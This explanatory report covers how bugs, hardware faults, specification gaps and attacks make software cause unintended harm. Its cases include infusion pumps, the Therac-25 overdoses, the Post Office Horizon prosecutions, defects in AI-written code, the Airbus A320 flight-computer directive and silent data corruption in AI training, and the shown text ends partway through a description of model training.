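# How Bugs, Misconfiguration, Specification Gaps and Hacking Make Software Cause Unintended Harm

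## What fault, failure and unintended harm mean

Software causes unintended harm when it injures people, loses them money or interrupts something they depend on, and nobody who built or ran it intended that. This can happen because a programmer writes a wrong instruction, a memory chip wears out, an administrator enters a wrong setting, the requirements omit a situation that later arises, or an intruder takes over a system built for a good purpose. Two branches of engineering deal with these problems. Dependability is the study of how far people can justifiably trust a system to do its job, and computer security is the study of keeping unauthorized people from reading, changing or stopping it.

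Research on accidents and research on attacks developed separately, each with its own vocabulary. In 1980 specialists in fault-tolerant computing formed a committee to agree on basic terms, and that effort led in 2004 to a classification covering both. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, separates three things that everyday speech runs together: a cause (the fault), a state (the error) and an event (the failure). Randell, one of its four co-authors, complained in *System Complexity, Dependability and Failures* (2008) that engineers used words such as flaw, bug, error and malfunction vaguely. He held that people must keep the three concepts apart, whatever names they choose.

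### The chain from fault to harm

An infusion pump is a bedside machine that delivers fluids and drugs into a patient's body at a controlled rate. Between 2005 and 2009, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) received about 56,000 reports of adverse events involving these pumps, and manufacturers carried out 87 recalls, according to the FDA's *Infusion Pump Improvement Initiative* (2010). The reports cover all kinds of problems, including user mistakes, but the FDA concluded that many came from poor design and engineering.

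In an imaginary case, a doctor orders 50 micrograms of a painkiller per hour. The bag holds 50 millilitres of fluid with 100 micrograms of the drug in each millilitre, so the pump should deliver half a millilitre an hour. The nurse types 50 while the screen shows milligrams, notices, and changes the unit to micrograms. The screen now shows micrograms, but the part of the program that calculates the flow still uses milligrams because a programmer forgot one line. A milligram is 1,000 micrograms, so the pump delivers 500 millilitres an hour and the bag, which should have lasted more than four days, is empty in six minutes.

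The forgotten line of code is the fault. The error is the wrong value in the pump's memory, 50 milligrams instead of 50 micrograms. A failure is an event at the boundary between a system and whoever relies on it, so it occurs when the pump starts delivering fluid at the wrong rate. The harm is the resulting effect on the patient.

Whether an event is a fault or a failure depends on where one draws that boundary, because every system is part of a larger one. Inside the pump, a failure of the unit-handling code is a fault for the code that calculates the flow. At the level of the ward, the whole pump is a component, and its failure is a fault in the ward's care of the patient. Randell therefore writes the chain with no beginning or end, with each failure becoming a fault one level up.

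Each step in the chain can occur without leading to the next. A fault does nothing until some input or condition triggers it, and until then engineers call it dormant, or latent. If every nurse on the ward picks the unit before typing the number, the forgotten line could stay dormant for the pump's whole working life. The FDA's *Infusion Pump Software Correction* describes a fault of this kind in a real pump, the Ivenix from Fresenius Kabi. The pump froze only when someone typed a rate with two leading zeros, such as 0010, the rate exceeded the limits in the pump's drug library (its stored list of permitted doses), and the user then pressed "Back" or "OK". Avižienis and colleagues think most of the design faults that remain in large, complex software also depend on rare combinations of internal state and outside requests, and are hard to reproduce. The best-known medical example is the Therac-25,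 a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s.

An error, too, can disappear before it does any damage. If the nurse is unsure of the entry, clears it, and retypes the dose with the right unit already on the screen, the correct value replaces the wrong one. The patient gets the right dose, although the fault is still in the code. Designers also add protection deliberately. Many newer pumps compare the settings with safety limits and alert the user when one falls outside them. Such a check helps only if it is applied to the value the motor will use; a check on the 50 micrograms shown on the screen would miss the error. A system can also have protection that nobody planned. Avižienis and colleagues remark that it is hard to build a system with no redundancy, and in the imaginary case the tubing might be too narrow to carry 500 millilitres an hour.

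Finally, the pump may fail without harming the patient. The nurse sees fluid streaming through the drip chamber and clamps the line within seconds. The nurse has to notice the problem unaided, because the screen shows the right dose and no alarm sounds. The pump has still failed, and someone should find out why, but the larger system of pump and nurse has kept the patient safe.

An infusion pump that sounds an alarm and stops can still seriously harm a patient who depends on a continuous drug. Avižienis and colleagues distinguish a fail-halt system, whose failures are all stoppages, from a fail-safe one, whose failures are all minor. The Ivenix pump froze in what its makers call a fail-stop alarm state, which could delay or interrupt treatment. According to the FDA, the severity of the harm depends on how quickly staff resolve the problem, how ill the patient is and how critical the drug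 is. By November 2025, Fresenius Kabi had reported two serious injuries from this anomaly and another, in which the pump overstated its remaining battery power and could shut down without the usual warnings. AABB's *Class I Recall Issued for Fresenius Kabi Ivenix Large Volume Pump Software* (2026), a notice from a blood-therapy association, adds that the pumps stayed in use while hospitals updated the software.

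### Who decides that a system has failed

In a variation of this case, the programmers forgot nothing. The specification, the written statement of what the pump must do, requires it to assume milligrams whenever the unit field is blank, and the program does so. A nurse leaves the field blank, and the patient receives 1,000 times the intended dose.

Avižienis and colleagues judge failure against a system's function, meaning what people intend the system to do, so this pump failed even though it met its specification. They treat the specification as a description of that function, which may itself be wrong. A service can fail because the specification "did not adequately describe the system function". They call this defect a specification fault, and their examples include unwarranted assumptions, inconsistencies and typing mistakes.

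Defining failure this way is useful in practice because specification gaps have led to serious accidents, and on the narrower definition an investigator would find no failure to explain in any of them. The definition is harder to apply, though, because an intended function exists partly in people's heads, and people may have had different things in mind. With a written specification, anyone can compare the program against it before the pump reaches a ward. The manufacturer of the imaginary pump might say that the manual told nurses to enter a unit, and the hospital might reply that no pump should accept a dose without one.

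The four authors accept that people may recognize such a failure only afterwards, from its effects, and that failures therefore "can be subjective and disputable". Randell goes further and describes a judgemental system, a third party alongside the system and its surroundings that decides whether a failure occurred. It could be an error-detecting circuit, an engineer with a copy of the specification, or a court of enquiry. Any of these judges can be mistaken, disagree with another judge, or reach different verdicts at different times.

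That does not make every verdict arbitrary. However the requirements are read, nobody who designed or bought the imaginary pump wanted a thousandfold overdose. Real disputes tend to be about how much blame belongs to the design and how much to the user. In 2010 the FDA acknowledged that some adverse events might be user error, but it found that many involved design deficiencies, which can themselves cause users to make mistakes. One of its examples is a screen that doesn't make clear whether to enter a patient's weight in pounds or kilograms.

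### Where faults come from, and what people meant by them

The same overdose could start in several different places.

| Where the fault lies | How the imaginary pump comes to deliver 1,000 times the dose |
|---|---|
| Code | The program keeps using milligrams after the nurse switches to micrograms |
| Hardware | A failing memory chip flips the stored bit that marks the unit |
| Settings | A pharmacist loads a drug library that lists the drug in milligrams by mistake |
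| Specification | The requirements say that a blank unit means milligrams |
| Outside action | An intruder on the hospital network changes the unit |

Most of these have counterparts in real pumps. The FDA lists hardware problems such as housings that break in routine use, batteries that fail early, and sparks or fires. FDA's *Infusion Pump Software Recall* describes a case similar to the one in the settings row, in which some of Baxter's Spectrum V6 pumps may have been shipped, or come back from service, with software for the V8 model.

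The two routes are conjecture, because the recall shows only that the wrong software version may be on the pumps. Either way, code that works correctly on one pump model can be a fault on another.

Some faults fit more than one category. FDA's *Examples of Reported Infusion Pump Problems* includes "key bounce", in which a pump registers one keystroke as several, so that a nurse enters 10 millilitres an hour and the device records 100. The agency classifies this as a software problem. But the contacts of a physical key bounce, and programmers normally write code to filter the bounces out, so an engineer could reasonably trace the problem to the keypad, the code, or a specification that didn't mention bouncing.

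Avižienis and colleagues classify faults more finely than the table does, using eight two-way distinctions. These include whether a fault arose during development or use, inside or outside the system, and from nature or from people. They find 31 of the 256 possible combinations likely. Many of the others make no sense, such as a deliberate fault caused by a cosmic ray.

Intent is the viewpoint that matters most for the word "unintended". A mistake is an action that the person doesn't realize is wrong, like the forgotten line. A bad decision is deliberate but not malicious: a manager leaves out the dose limit check to save money, or a designer drops it because nurses complained about the alarms. People often recognize such a decision as a fault only after something goes wrong. A malicious action is meant to cause harm. The authors also separate honest accidents from incompetence, which can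 belong to a whole organization. Their example is a replacement for the US air traffic control system that never went into service and wasted $1.5 billion.

One accident can involve several of these at once. Suppose an intruder raises the dose through a network connection that the manufacturer left without a password to make installation easier, and the hospital has switched off the limit check. The overdose then results from a malicious outside action, a bad design decision and a wrong setting, so calling it only an attack or only a design flaw would be incomplete. Randell regards multiple faults as the typical case, and gives the example of a hacker exploiting a programmer's bug. An outside action usually does harm only if there is an internal fault that lets it, and the 2004 taxonomy calls that fault a vulnerability. The taxonomy compares an intruder who finds an unguarded entrance to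 radiation that reaches a chip through missing shielding. It also describes an attacker who heats a computer's memory with a hairdryer to get past its software security, which is both a hardware fault and an attack.

### Reliability, safety and security

Avižienis and colleagues define reliability as continuity of correct service, safety as the absence of catastrophic consequences for a system's users and surroundings, and security as the absence of unauthorized access to the system or interference with it. A system can have any one of these properties and lack another.

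A pump that runs correctly for ten years and then delivers a single fatal overdose is very reliable but still unsafe. Engineers who measure reliability against written requirements can even call the pump that treats a blank unit as milligrams perfectly reliable, since it produces the same lethal result every time. A pump that keeps stopping is unreliable, but it may be safe enough if it delivers only routine fluids and a spare is nearby.

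A device that otherwise works well can be insecure. In 2015 the FDA warned hospitals about Hospira's Symbiq pump. According to the American Hospital Association (2015), an unauthorized user could reach the pump through a hospital network and change the dose, though the FDA knew of no patient harmed and no such intrusion in a hospital. Conversely, a pump in a locked room with no network connection may be quite secure and still contain the forgotten line.

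All three are matters of degree. The four authors write that systems are "never totally available, reliable, safe, or secure" because some faults are unavoidable. They call a system dependable if its failures are no more frequent or severe than is acceptable, so someone has to decide what is acceptable. The aims can also conflict. For example, a pump that halts at every doubtful reading may prevent some overdoses but interrupt more treatments.

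### Unintended by whom?

The useful definition of "unintended harm" is injury, loss or disruption that a system's makers and operators did not intend, even if somebody else did. If an intruder deliberately causes an overdose by turning up the dose on a hospital's pump, the harm is still unintended in this sense because neither the manufacturer nor the hospital intended it.

This puts a crime in the same category as an accident because, to a patient deciding whether to trust the pump, both overdoses are outcomes that its makers meant to prevent and did not. The two still differ in ways that matter for prevention, because a dormant bug causes harm only if the triggering input happens to occur, whereas an attacker looks for that input. That difference is between the faults rather than the outcomes, and classifying faults by intent already accounts for it.

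Avižienis and colleagues count corrupt insiders as intruders, along with operators who exceed their rights. By the same reasoning, if one programmer secretly plants code to injure patients, the programmer intends the harm but the company does not. If the company sets out to injure them, the harm is fully intended and outside the subject of this report.

The case is harder when a company learns of the forgotten line but ships the pump anyway because a correction would delay the launch. The company does not aim to cause an overdose, so any overdose that follows is unintended. But its decision to ship was deliberate, and a court could still hold it responsible for a harm it foresaw but did not want.

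## Bugs in program code

A bug is a fault in program code, like the forgotten line in the imaginary pump. Code does not wear out, so a bug is present in every copy of a program from the day the program ships, although it may not cause a failure for years.

Some bugs appear only with a particular input, such as the rate with two leading zeros that froze the Ivenix pump. Others depend on timing, as when two parts of a program run at once and the result is wrong only if a particular one finishes first. Still others appear only under heavy load, so a program with room for 1,000 waiting requests may work perfectly until it has to hold 1,001. Testers can try only a small share of the possible combinations of input, timing and load, and the rest may not come up in ordinary use for years.

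### The Therac-25 overdoses

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company, installed eleven Therac-25 radiation therapy machines in the United States and Canada. Between June 1985 and January 1987, these machines gave six patients massive overdoses. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, reconstructed the accidents from lawsuits, government files and correspondence. They had no detailed information from AECL about how it developed the software. One programmer wrote it, and AECL employees who testified could say nothing about the programmer's training or experience.

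The machine worked in two modes. For shallow tumours it fired electrons, which magnets spread out to a safe concentration. For deeper tumours it fired electrons at a target to produce X-rays, using about 100 times the beam current. A cone-shaped filter then evened out the X-rays and absorbed much of their energy. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path for each mode. A third turntable position held a mirror and an ordinary light, which operators used to aim the machine while the beam was off. The main danger was that the strong beam might come on with the turntable in the wrong place.

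A normal single treatment delivers about 200 rads, the unit of absorbed radiation that clinics used at the time.

| Date and place | Estimated dose in rads | What happened to the patient | Software cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1985, Marietta, Georgia | 15,000 to 20,000 | Lost a breast and the use of a shoulder and arm | Never established |
| July 1985, Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000 to 17,000 | Died of cancer in November; would have needed a hip replacement because of the overdose | Never established |
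| December 1985, Yakima, Washington | Unknown, probably much lower than in the 1987 case | Chronic skin ulcer and skin grafts; survived with minor disability | Never established |
| March 1986, Tyler, Texas | 16,500 to 25,000 | Paralysis; died of complications five months later | Race between editing and setup |
| April 1986, Tyler, Texas | Over 4,000 by the hospital's measurement, 25,000 by AECL's | Brain injury; died three weeks later | Race between editing and setup |
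| January 1987, Yakima, Washington | 8,000 to 10,000, instead of 86 | Already had terminal cancer; died of complications in April | Counter that wrapped to zero |

The doses are uncertain because the amount varied enormously from machine to machine when clinics later simulated the faults.

The first patient told the technician in Marietta that the machine had burned her, and the technician replied that this was impossible. The hospital's physicist, Tim Still, asked AECL whether the machine could fire electrons without spreading them. Three days later, AECL's engineers told him that the machine could not do this.

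In Hamilton the machine paused five times, each time reporting that it had delivered no dose. After each of the first four pauses, the operator pressed a key to continue. AECL blamed a faulty switch that sensed the turntable's position, although it could not reproduce the fault. It modified the machines and told hospitals that the hazard rate had improved by a factor of at least 100,000.

That figure misled the staff at Yakima when a patient developed striped burns three months after the modification. They looked for other explanations and even X-rayed the patient's heating pad to see whether its wires matched the stripes. Although AECL had investigated the Hamilton overdose months before, it wrote to them that no malfunction or operator error could have caused the damage, and that there had apparently been no similar injuries elsewhere.

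After the first accident in Tyler, AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day, found nothing, and suggested that the patient had received an electric shock. An independent engineering firm ruled that out. The hospital resumed treatment on April 7, 1986, and the second overdose followed four days later. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, immediately stopped using the machine. He and the operator, who remembered the exact keystrokes, repeated them until they could reproduce the malfunction at will. It depended mainly on how fast the operator typed.

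### The race and the counter

Most patients at Tyler received X-rays, so the operator was used to typing "x" for the mode. Both victims were supposed to receive electrons. Each time, the operator typed "x" by habit, noticed, and changed it to "e". From AECL's description of the code, Leveson and Turner explain how this ordinary correction led to an overdose:

1. The operator enters the prescription and moves the cursor to the command line at the bottom of the screen. A flag in the computer's memory now marks data entry as complete.
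2. A setup routine has already read the mode, looked up the beam settings for X-rays, and started to adjust a set of magnets. This takes about eight seconds.
3. During those eight seconds a delay routine runs several times. It looks for changes by the operator only while a second flag is on, and it switches that flag off at the end of its own first run. After that, the program no longer notices changes.
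4. The operator moves the cursor up, changes "x" to "e" and returns to the command line, all within the eight seconds. The screen now shows electron mode, and another routine, running at the same time, moves the turntable to the electron position.
5. The setup routine finishes, sees that data entry is complete, and passes control to the next stage. It never reads the mode again, so the beam keeps its X-ray settings.

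The patient therefore received a beam meant for X-rays without the target and filter that should have been in its path. The software did not check whether the turntable's position matched the beam settings. Programmers call this kind of bug a race condition, because the outcome depends on which of two activities finishes first. This dependence on timing also explains why the machine could treat more than 500 patients at Tyler before the first accident there. A beginner would probably have typed too slowly to trigger the bug. Hager needed practice to trigger it, and AECL's engineer could not reproduce the malfunction until Hager explained that the editing had to be fast.

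The operator had little chance of recognizing the overdose. The screen displayed "Malfunction 54", which the manuals did not explain, and a reading of 6 units out of the 202 requested. The reading was low because the intense beam had overwhelmed the instruments that measured it. Operators were also used to harmless stoppages; a therapist at another clinic reported about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. At the first Tyler accident, the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken, so the operator pressed the key to proceed without knowing that the patient was getting up to look for help.

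AECL's first remedy was a letter telling clinics to remove the cap from the up-arrow key and tape its contacts open. The FDA objected that the letter described neither the defect nor the hazard.

The bug behind the 1987 overdose at Yakima affected a later stage of setup. While the machine waits for the operator to finish preparing the treatment, a routine runs several hundred times, adding one to a number called Class3 on each pass. Another routine checks the turntable only if Class3 is not zero. Adding one each time presumably seemed an easy way to keep the number above zero.

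But Class3 was stored in a single byte, which can hold only values from 0 to 255, so adding one to 255 produced 0. On every 256th pass, therefore, the software did not check the turntable. The operator at Yakima had moved the turntable to the mirror position to see where the beam would fall, and then gave the "set" command just when Class3 was zero. The software turned on the full beam with the mirror still in its path. AECL could not reproduce the accident and found the bug by examining the code, but Leveson and Turner consider the explanation fairly well established. The bug was fixed by having the program set Class3 to a fixed nonzero value on each pass.

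### The missing interlocks

The Therac-20, an older model, contained the same race condition but injured nobody, because its hardware interlocks prevented the beam from turning on when the settings were wrong. Hardware interlocks are circuits or mechanical devices that physically prevent a dangerous action, whatever the software commands.

The Therac-20 at the University of Chicago had been blowing fuses from the start, sometimes three times a week when a new class of students was learning to use it, and then not at all for months. After the Tyler accidents, Frank Borger, a physicist at the university, found that certain editing sequences blew the fuses, and traced the problem to the same bug that had killed the patients in Tyler.

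When AECL designed the Therac-25, it reused routines from the Therac-20 but replaced many of the hardware interlocks with software checks. The old interlocks had hidden the bug in the reused routines by preventing its effects. AECL's 1983 safety analysis apparently left out software errors. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, without justifying the number.

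Leveson and Turner argue that calling software the cause of the Therac-25 deaths is nearly useless. If it were the whole cause, the only remedies would be perfect software, which they think impossible, or no software at all. They also blame the removal of the interlocks, overconfidence in the risk figures, apparently poor programming practice, and AECL's failure to follow up complaints. Leveson's *Medical Devices*, an appendix to the textbook *Safeware*, adds that AECL confused reliability with safety. The software had worked tens of thousands of times before it overdosed anyone. Leveson advises assuming that there "will always be another software bug" and building the machine so that no single bug can kill.

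Correct code would have prevented the Tyler deaths, but the Therac-20 is strong evidence that the bugs alone were not sufficient to cause them. An interlock can also stop a bug that its designer did not anticipate. After Hamilton, an independent consultant recommended a separate device to verify the turntable's position, and in November 1985 Canadian regulators asked AECL to install one. AECL did not do so until after the last overdose. One of its managers later acknowledged that the changes planned after Tyler would have prevented the second Yakima accident, even though a different bug caused it. Yakima had not yet received those changes.

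The case is weaker for the three earlier overdoses, because nobody knows what went wrong. An FDA official thought the Hamilton accident was probably the same as the last one at Yakima. If so, a device that kept the beam off whenever the turntable was out of place would have protected the Hamilton patient too.

### Harm through trust in the output

The Therac-25's bugs injured people physically, but a bug can also do great harm by producing a false number that people believe. Around September 1999, the British Post Office began to install Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches. Postmasters ran most of these branches under contract and were liable for losses. If a branch held less cash or stock than its Horizon accounts showed, the Post Office could demand that the postmaster pay the shortfall.

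If a customer deposits £500 and the system records the deposit twice, its records will show £1,000 in the till when there is only £500. It will therefore report a £500 shortfall, although no money has been lost or stolen. Double-entry bookkeeping records every transaction in two places, so that a mistake in one upsets the balance. It would not reveal this error, because the duplicate is also a complete pair of entries and the books still balance. Only outside evidence, such as the customer's own records, would show that the second deposit never happened.

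According to the High Court of Justice's *Technical Appendix to Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"* (2019), Horizon handled about 6 million transactions a day, and its calculations were mostly simple arithmetic. The accounts could still be wrong, because adding up a wrong list correctly gives a wrong total. The judge's *Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects* (2019) lists the bugs and the years in which they occurred. The Receipts and Payments Mismatch bug, for example, occurred mainly between August and October 2010.

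The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) found in the first volume of its report that some Fujitsu employees knew before the launch that Horizon could show false losses and gains. Postmasters began complaining almost as soon as the system arrived. The inquiry's chair, Wyn Williams, concluded that a number of Post Office employees, some of them senior, knew or should have known that the system could be wrong. The Post Office still maintained what Williams calls "the fiction that its data was always accurate". From 2000 to 2013 it used Horizon data to prosecute people in England and Wales for theft, fraud and false accounting, and prosecutors in Scotland and Northern Ireland brought similar cases.

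Williams estimates that courts convicted about 1,000 people on the basis of Horizon evidence. Another 50 to 60, possibly more, were prosecuted but not convicted. Many thousands were held responsible for losses that did not exist, and some went bankrupt. Families attribute 13 suicides to the scandal. Williams could not definitively establish the cause of these deaths, but considers a link to the scandal a real possibility. At least 59 people told the inquiry that they had contemplated suicide, and ten of them said they had attempted it. The Post Office did not challenge these accounts at the inquiry. By September 30, 2026, the compensation schemes had paid about £1.73 billion to more than 14,000 claimants, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*.

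Some shortfalls were real and came from mistakes by postmasters or their staff, which must have made the false ones harder to recognize. The legal process could also hide the error. Williams has little doubt that lawyers advised many of the accused to plead guilty to false accounting, because a theft conviction would probably have meant immediate prison. Those who pleaded guilty had no trial at which to contest the data, so their convictions could seem to confirm that Horizon was right.

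As with the Therac-25, the organization responsible for the system answered complaints by insisting that it could not be at fault. A hardware interlock could not have blocked a prosecution, but a rule against charging people or making them pay without independent evidence that money was missing would have been an equivalent safeguard.

The rest of the inquiry's report is due to address how far Fujitsu, the Post Office or particular people are to blame. Williams (2026), in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*, announced in July that the five remaining volumes would be published together and were still some months away. In mid-November the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's website still had only the first volume. Williams has therefore not yet published the detailed evidence for his stated conclusions about who knew of the bugs.

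### How many bugs a program contains

Nobody can count all the bugs in a large program, because some are still latent. Published totals include only the bugs that people have found, so they depend on how hard people looked. The Therac-25's software ran on a computer with 32K of memory, tiny by present standards. Two of its bugs came to light because they injured people. The FDA then identified two more hazards: certain editing keys could start the beam, and very low prescribed doses made the program substitute other values without telling the operator. AECL's final plan in July 1987 included 23 further software changes, some of which corrected errors that reviewers had found. Even then, an FDA official would not say with certainty that every dangerous software problem was gone.

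Reviewers can estimate how many bugs they have missed by comparing what they found independently. Suppose one reviewer finds 20 bugs, another finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first one's bugs, so a reasonable guess is that the second reviewer's 15 are half of all the bugs, which makes 30 in total. Together they have found 25 distinct bugs, which leaves about 5. The method assumes that every bug is equally easy to find, but a race condition that needs an edit within eight seconds is much harder to find than a misspelled message. The true number of missed bugs is therefore likely to be higher.

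Engineers often count bugs per thousand lines of code so that they can compare large programs with small ones. This corrects for size but not for differences in how hard teams look for bugs or what they count as one. A team that tests thoroughly and records every spelling mistake can report a higher rate than a careless team with worse code. A fair comparison has to find and count bugs the same way in both programs.

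### Code written by AI

*Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025) compared more than 500,000 samples of Python and Java code written by people and by AI. The AI code was generally simpler and more repetitive but contained more high-risk security vulnerabilities, while the human code had more problems that make software hard to maintain.

In *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, the same researchers (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026) added a third language, C, and found an exception. They collected 787,562 functions (small units of code that each do one job) from more than 34,000 public software projects. They gave each function's written description to AI models from the GPT, DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder families, which wrote their own versions. Analysis programs then searched the original and AI-written functions for suspicious patterns.

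In Python and Java, the AI versions again had more security problems, and more severe ones. In C, where programmers manage memory by hand, the human versions had more of the serious memory errors. The other defects differed mainly in type. AI code had many simple, repeated flaws, such as inputs that a function never uses, while human code had the problems typical of old programs that many people have changed.

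The evidence does not show whether AI code has more or fewer bugs overall than human code. The analysis programs count warnings, which are not confirmed bugs. Some warnings, such as one about an unused input, may be harmless, and a function with no warnings can still calculate the wrong dose. The AI functions were about half as long as the human ones, so an equal number of warnings per function would mean about twice as many per line. The models also worked from a short description, whereas the human authors knew the rest of the program.

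The models in the main comparison are no longer the best available, so the researchers also tested a newer one, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, on 600 tasks. The tools reported defects in about two thirds of its answers and security problems in about one third. The researchers had picked tasks that were especially prone to problems, so these shares do not apply to everyday programming, but they do show that the problems persisted in the newer model. Many of the security findings involved concurrency, the handling of several activities at once, as did the Tyler race.

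Whether bugs remain in code may depend as much on who reviews it as on who writes it. Improta and colleagues point out that programmers developed their review habits and tools on human code, so they may look for the wrong mistakes in code written by a model. They cite a large study of AI-written changes to real projects, in which developers never fixed a substantial fraction of the problems those changes introduced.

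## Faults in hardware and the physical surroundings

A program without bugs can still give a wrong answer if the machine running it computes something incorrectly. A processor is a physical device that can contain billions of tiny switches. It can produce errors because its design is flawed, because a particular chip is defective or worn out, or because radiation briefly disturbs it. Programmers normally assume that the machine's arithmetic is correct, and most mathematical proofs that a program is correct depend on the same assumption.

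A hardware design flaw, like a software bug, is present in every copy. The best-known example is the division flaw in Intel's Pentium processor, which the mathematician Thomas Nicely made public in 1994 after getting wrong results in calculations with prime numbers. The Pentium calculated quotients using a table built into the chip, and five of the table's entries were missing. Few divisions used those entries, but dividing 4,195,835 by 3,145,727 did, and gave 1.33374 instead of 1.33382. Intel estimated that an ordinary spreadsheet user would meet such an error once in 27,000 years, while IBM estimated once every 24 days. Intel eventually offered to replace the chips and took a charge of $475 million.

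*LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2026) describes faults in individual chips, including manufacturing defects that testing misses, weak parts that fail early in use, and circuits that degrade with age. A chip with one of these faults may make mistakes only at certain temperatures or voltages, or with certain data.

Radiation usually causes temporary errors. A fast particle strikes a chip and flips a stored bit from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0, but doesn't damage the chip.

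The type of fault determines which checks work. Repeating a calculation on the same chip exposes most temporary errors caused by particle strikes, because a particle is unlikely to strike the same place twice. A defective chip may repeat its mistake, so the calculation has to be repeated on a different chip. If the fault is in the design, the second chip must also have a different design, since two Pentiums with the same division flaw would produce the same wrong quotient.

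### What one flipped bit can do

Suppose the infusion pump from the earlier example stores a dose of 50 in eight bits. From left to right, the bits are worth 128, 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, and the number is the sum of the values of the bits set to 1.

| Stored bits | What happened | Dose |
|---|---|---|
| 00110010 | Nothing | 50 |
| 00110011 | The last bit flipped | 51 |
| 01110010 | The second bit flipped | 114 |
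| 10110010 | The first bit flipped | 178 |

A flipped bit can do far more damage in the format computers use for fractions and very large numbers. The format works like scientific notation and stores 50 as 1.5625 × 2⁵. In bfloat16, a 16-bit version common in AI training, flipping the last bit of the fraction changes 50 to 50.25. Flipping one of the exponent bits can change 2⁵ to 2⁶⁹, which turns 50 into about 922 billion billion.

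### The Airbus A320 directive

On October 30, 2025, JetBlue Flight 1230 from Cancún to Newark was cruising in smooth air at 35,000 feet when its nose suddenly dropped. The Airbus A320 lost about 100 feet of altitude. Eighteen passengers and four flight attendants suffered minor injuries, and the crew diverted to Tampa. These details come from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report reproduced by NTSB Reports (2025), an independent database.

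On an A320, computers translate the pilots' commands into movements of the control surfaces. The elevator aileron computers (ELACs) control, among other things, the elevators, which tilt the nose up or down. According to AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*, the airline traced the problem to one of these computers and replaced it.

On November 28, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation might corrupt data essential to the flight controls. The same day, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued an emergency directive requiring airlines to replace or modify every affected elevator aileron computer (ELAC) before the aircraft's next passenger flight. The agency warned that, in the worst case, the elevators could move without a command and overload the aircraft's structure.

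About 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected. The weakness came from combining the computer's hardware with a recent software version, L104, so mechanics could fix most aircraft by going back to the previous version. This took a few hours at most, according to ch-aviation's *Airlines scramble to fix A320 flight controls issue*. About 1,000 older jets needed new hardware, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Kammel and Philip's *Airbus warns A320 fleet needs software fix after incident* (2025). For the roughly 550 US aircraft that might need the change, the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) estimates three hours of labour each, or $255, plus an unknown sum for parts. By the following Monday, fewer than 100 aircraft worldwide still needed fixing, according to FLYING's *U.S. Airlines Avoid Major Impact From Airbus ELAC Issue*.

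Older software could protect an aircraft from radiation because airliners rely partly on software to notice damaged data. Daniels (2026), in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, explains that airliners rely mainly on several computers checking one another. They do not use radiation-hardened chips, which are bigger and slower and need more power. Daniels, an engineer who worked on the landing gear software of the Airbus A380, suspects that L104 added a function that the other computers did not check and that the software did not protect well enough. Daniels calls this a guess, and Airbus had released no details that would confirm it.

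Radiation is the suspected cause, but this has not been established. The NTSB's report mentions the design of the ELAC software as a possible contributing factor and says the investigation is continuing. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which replaced the emergency directive in July, still calls a malfunction of the computer only a "possible contributing factor" and does not mention radiation.

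The main evidence for radiation comes from ruling out other causes. According to *Single Event Upset*, an article from SIDC, a Belgian space-weather centre, Airbus tried various scenarios on a simulator connected to real aircraft parts and ruled out all of them except a bit flipped by radiation. That is a good reason to suspect radiation, but the true cause might be one that Airbus didn't test.

The Sun is an unlikely source. SIDC found no burst of solar protons that day and considers a cosmic ray from deep space more plausible. Clive Dyer, a radiation expert at the University of Surrey, made the same argument in *Struck by a cosmic ray*. According to the University of Surrey, radiation at cruising altitude rose to almost ten times its normal level on November 11, but that was 12 days after the flight.

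An earlier accident is a reason for caution about blaming radiation. In 2008 a Qantas Airbus A330 pitched down over the Indian Ocean, injuring more than 100 people. According to SIDC, Australian investigators blamed both false readings from a sensor unit and flight control software that could treat two spikes in those readings as a real danger. They judged a radiation upset extremely unlikely.

### Errors that raise no alarm

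Everyone on Flight 1230 noticed the failure, but a chip in a data centre can return a wrong number without any sign of trouble. Engineers call this silent data corruption. People can also damage data, as in the database mishap that led the FAA to halt departures across the US in January 2023, but hardware can damage it even when everyone follows the right procedure.

Most large computers have error-correcting memory, which stores a few extra check bits with each piece of data. The usual kind can repair one flipped bit and detect two, but it can't detect errors made before the data reaches memory. If a faulty processor adds 2 and 3 and gets 7, the memory stores 7 with check bits that match it, so later checks find no error. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) lists two other gaps: data moving along unprotected connections,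 and three or more bits flipping at once.

In 2021 engineers at two large companies showed that processors in ordinary data centres were making calculation errors. *Cores that don't count*, by Hochschild and colleagues at Google, reported a few faulty cores (the units of a processor that do the calculating) for every several thousand machines. One core encrypted data wrongly but reversed its own mistake when decrypting, so a test on that core alone found nothing wrong. Decrypting the same data on any other core produced gibberish.

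Dixit and colleagues at Facebook (now Meta) traced missing database files to a processor core that calculated 1.1 to the power of 53 as 0 instead of 156, though it calculated 1.1 to the power of 52 correctly. The program used such results to work out file sizes, so it treated some files as empty and skipped them.

### Training AI on faulty machines

Large AI training runs use thousands of chips for weeks or months, so even a rare defect is likely to turn up. Meta attributed six interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3 to silent data corruption, and Google estimated that it encountered such an event every week or two while training Gemini.

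A language model consists largely of numbers called weights, which training adjusts in steps. In each step, a forward pass makes predictions, and the loss measures how wrong they are. A backward pass then calculates gradients, which indicate how to change each weight to reduce the loss.

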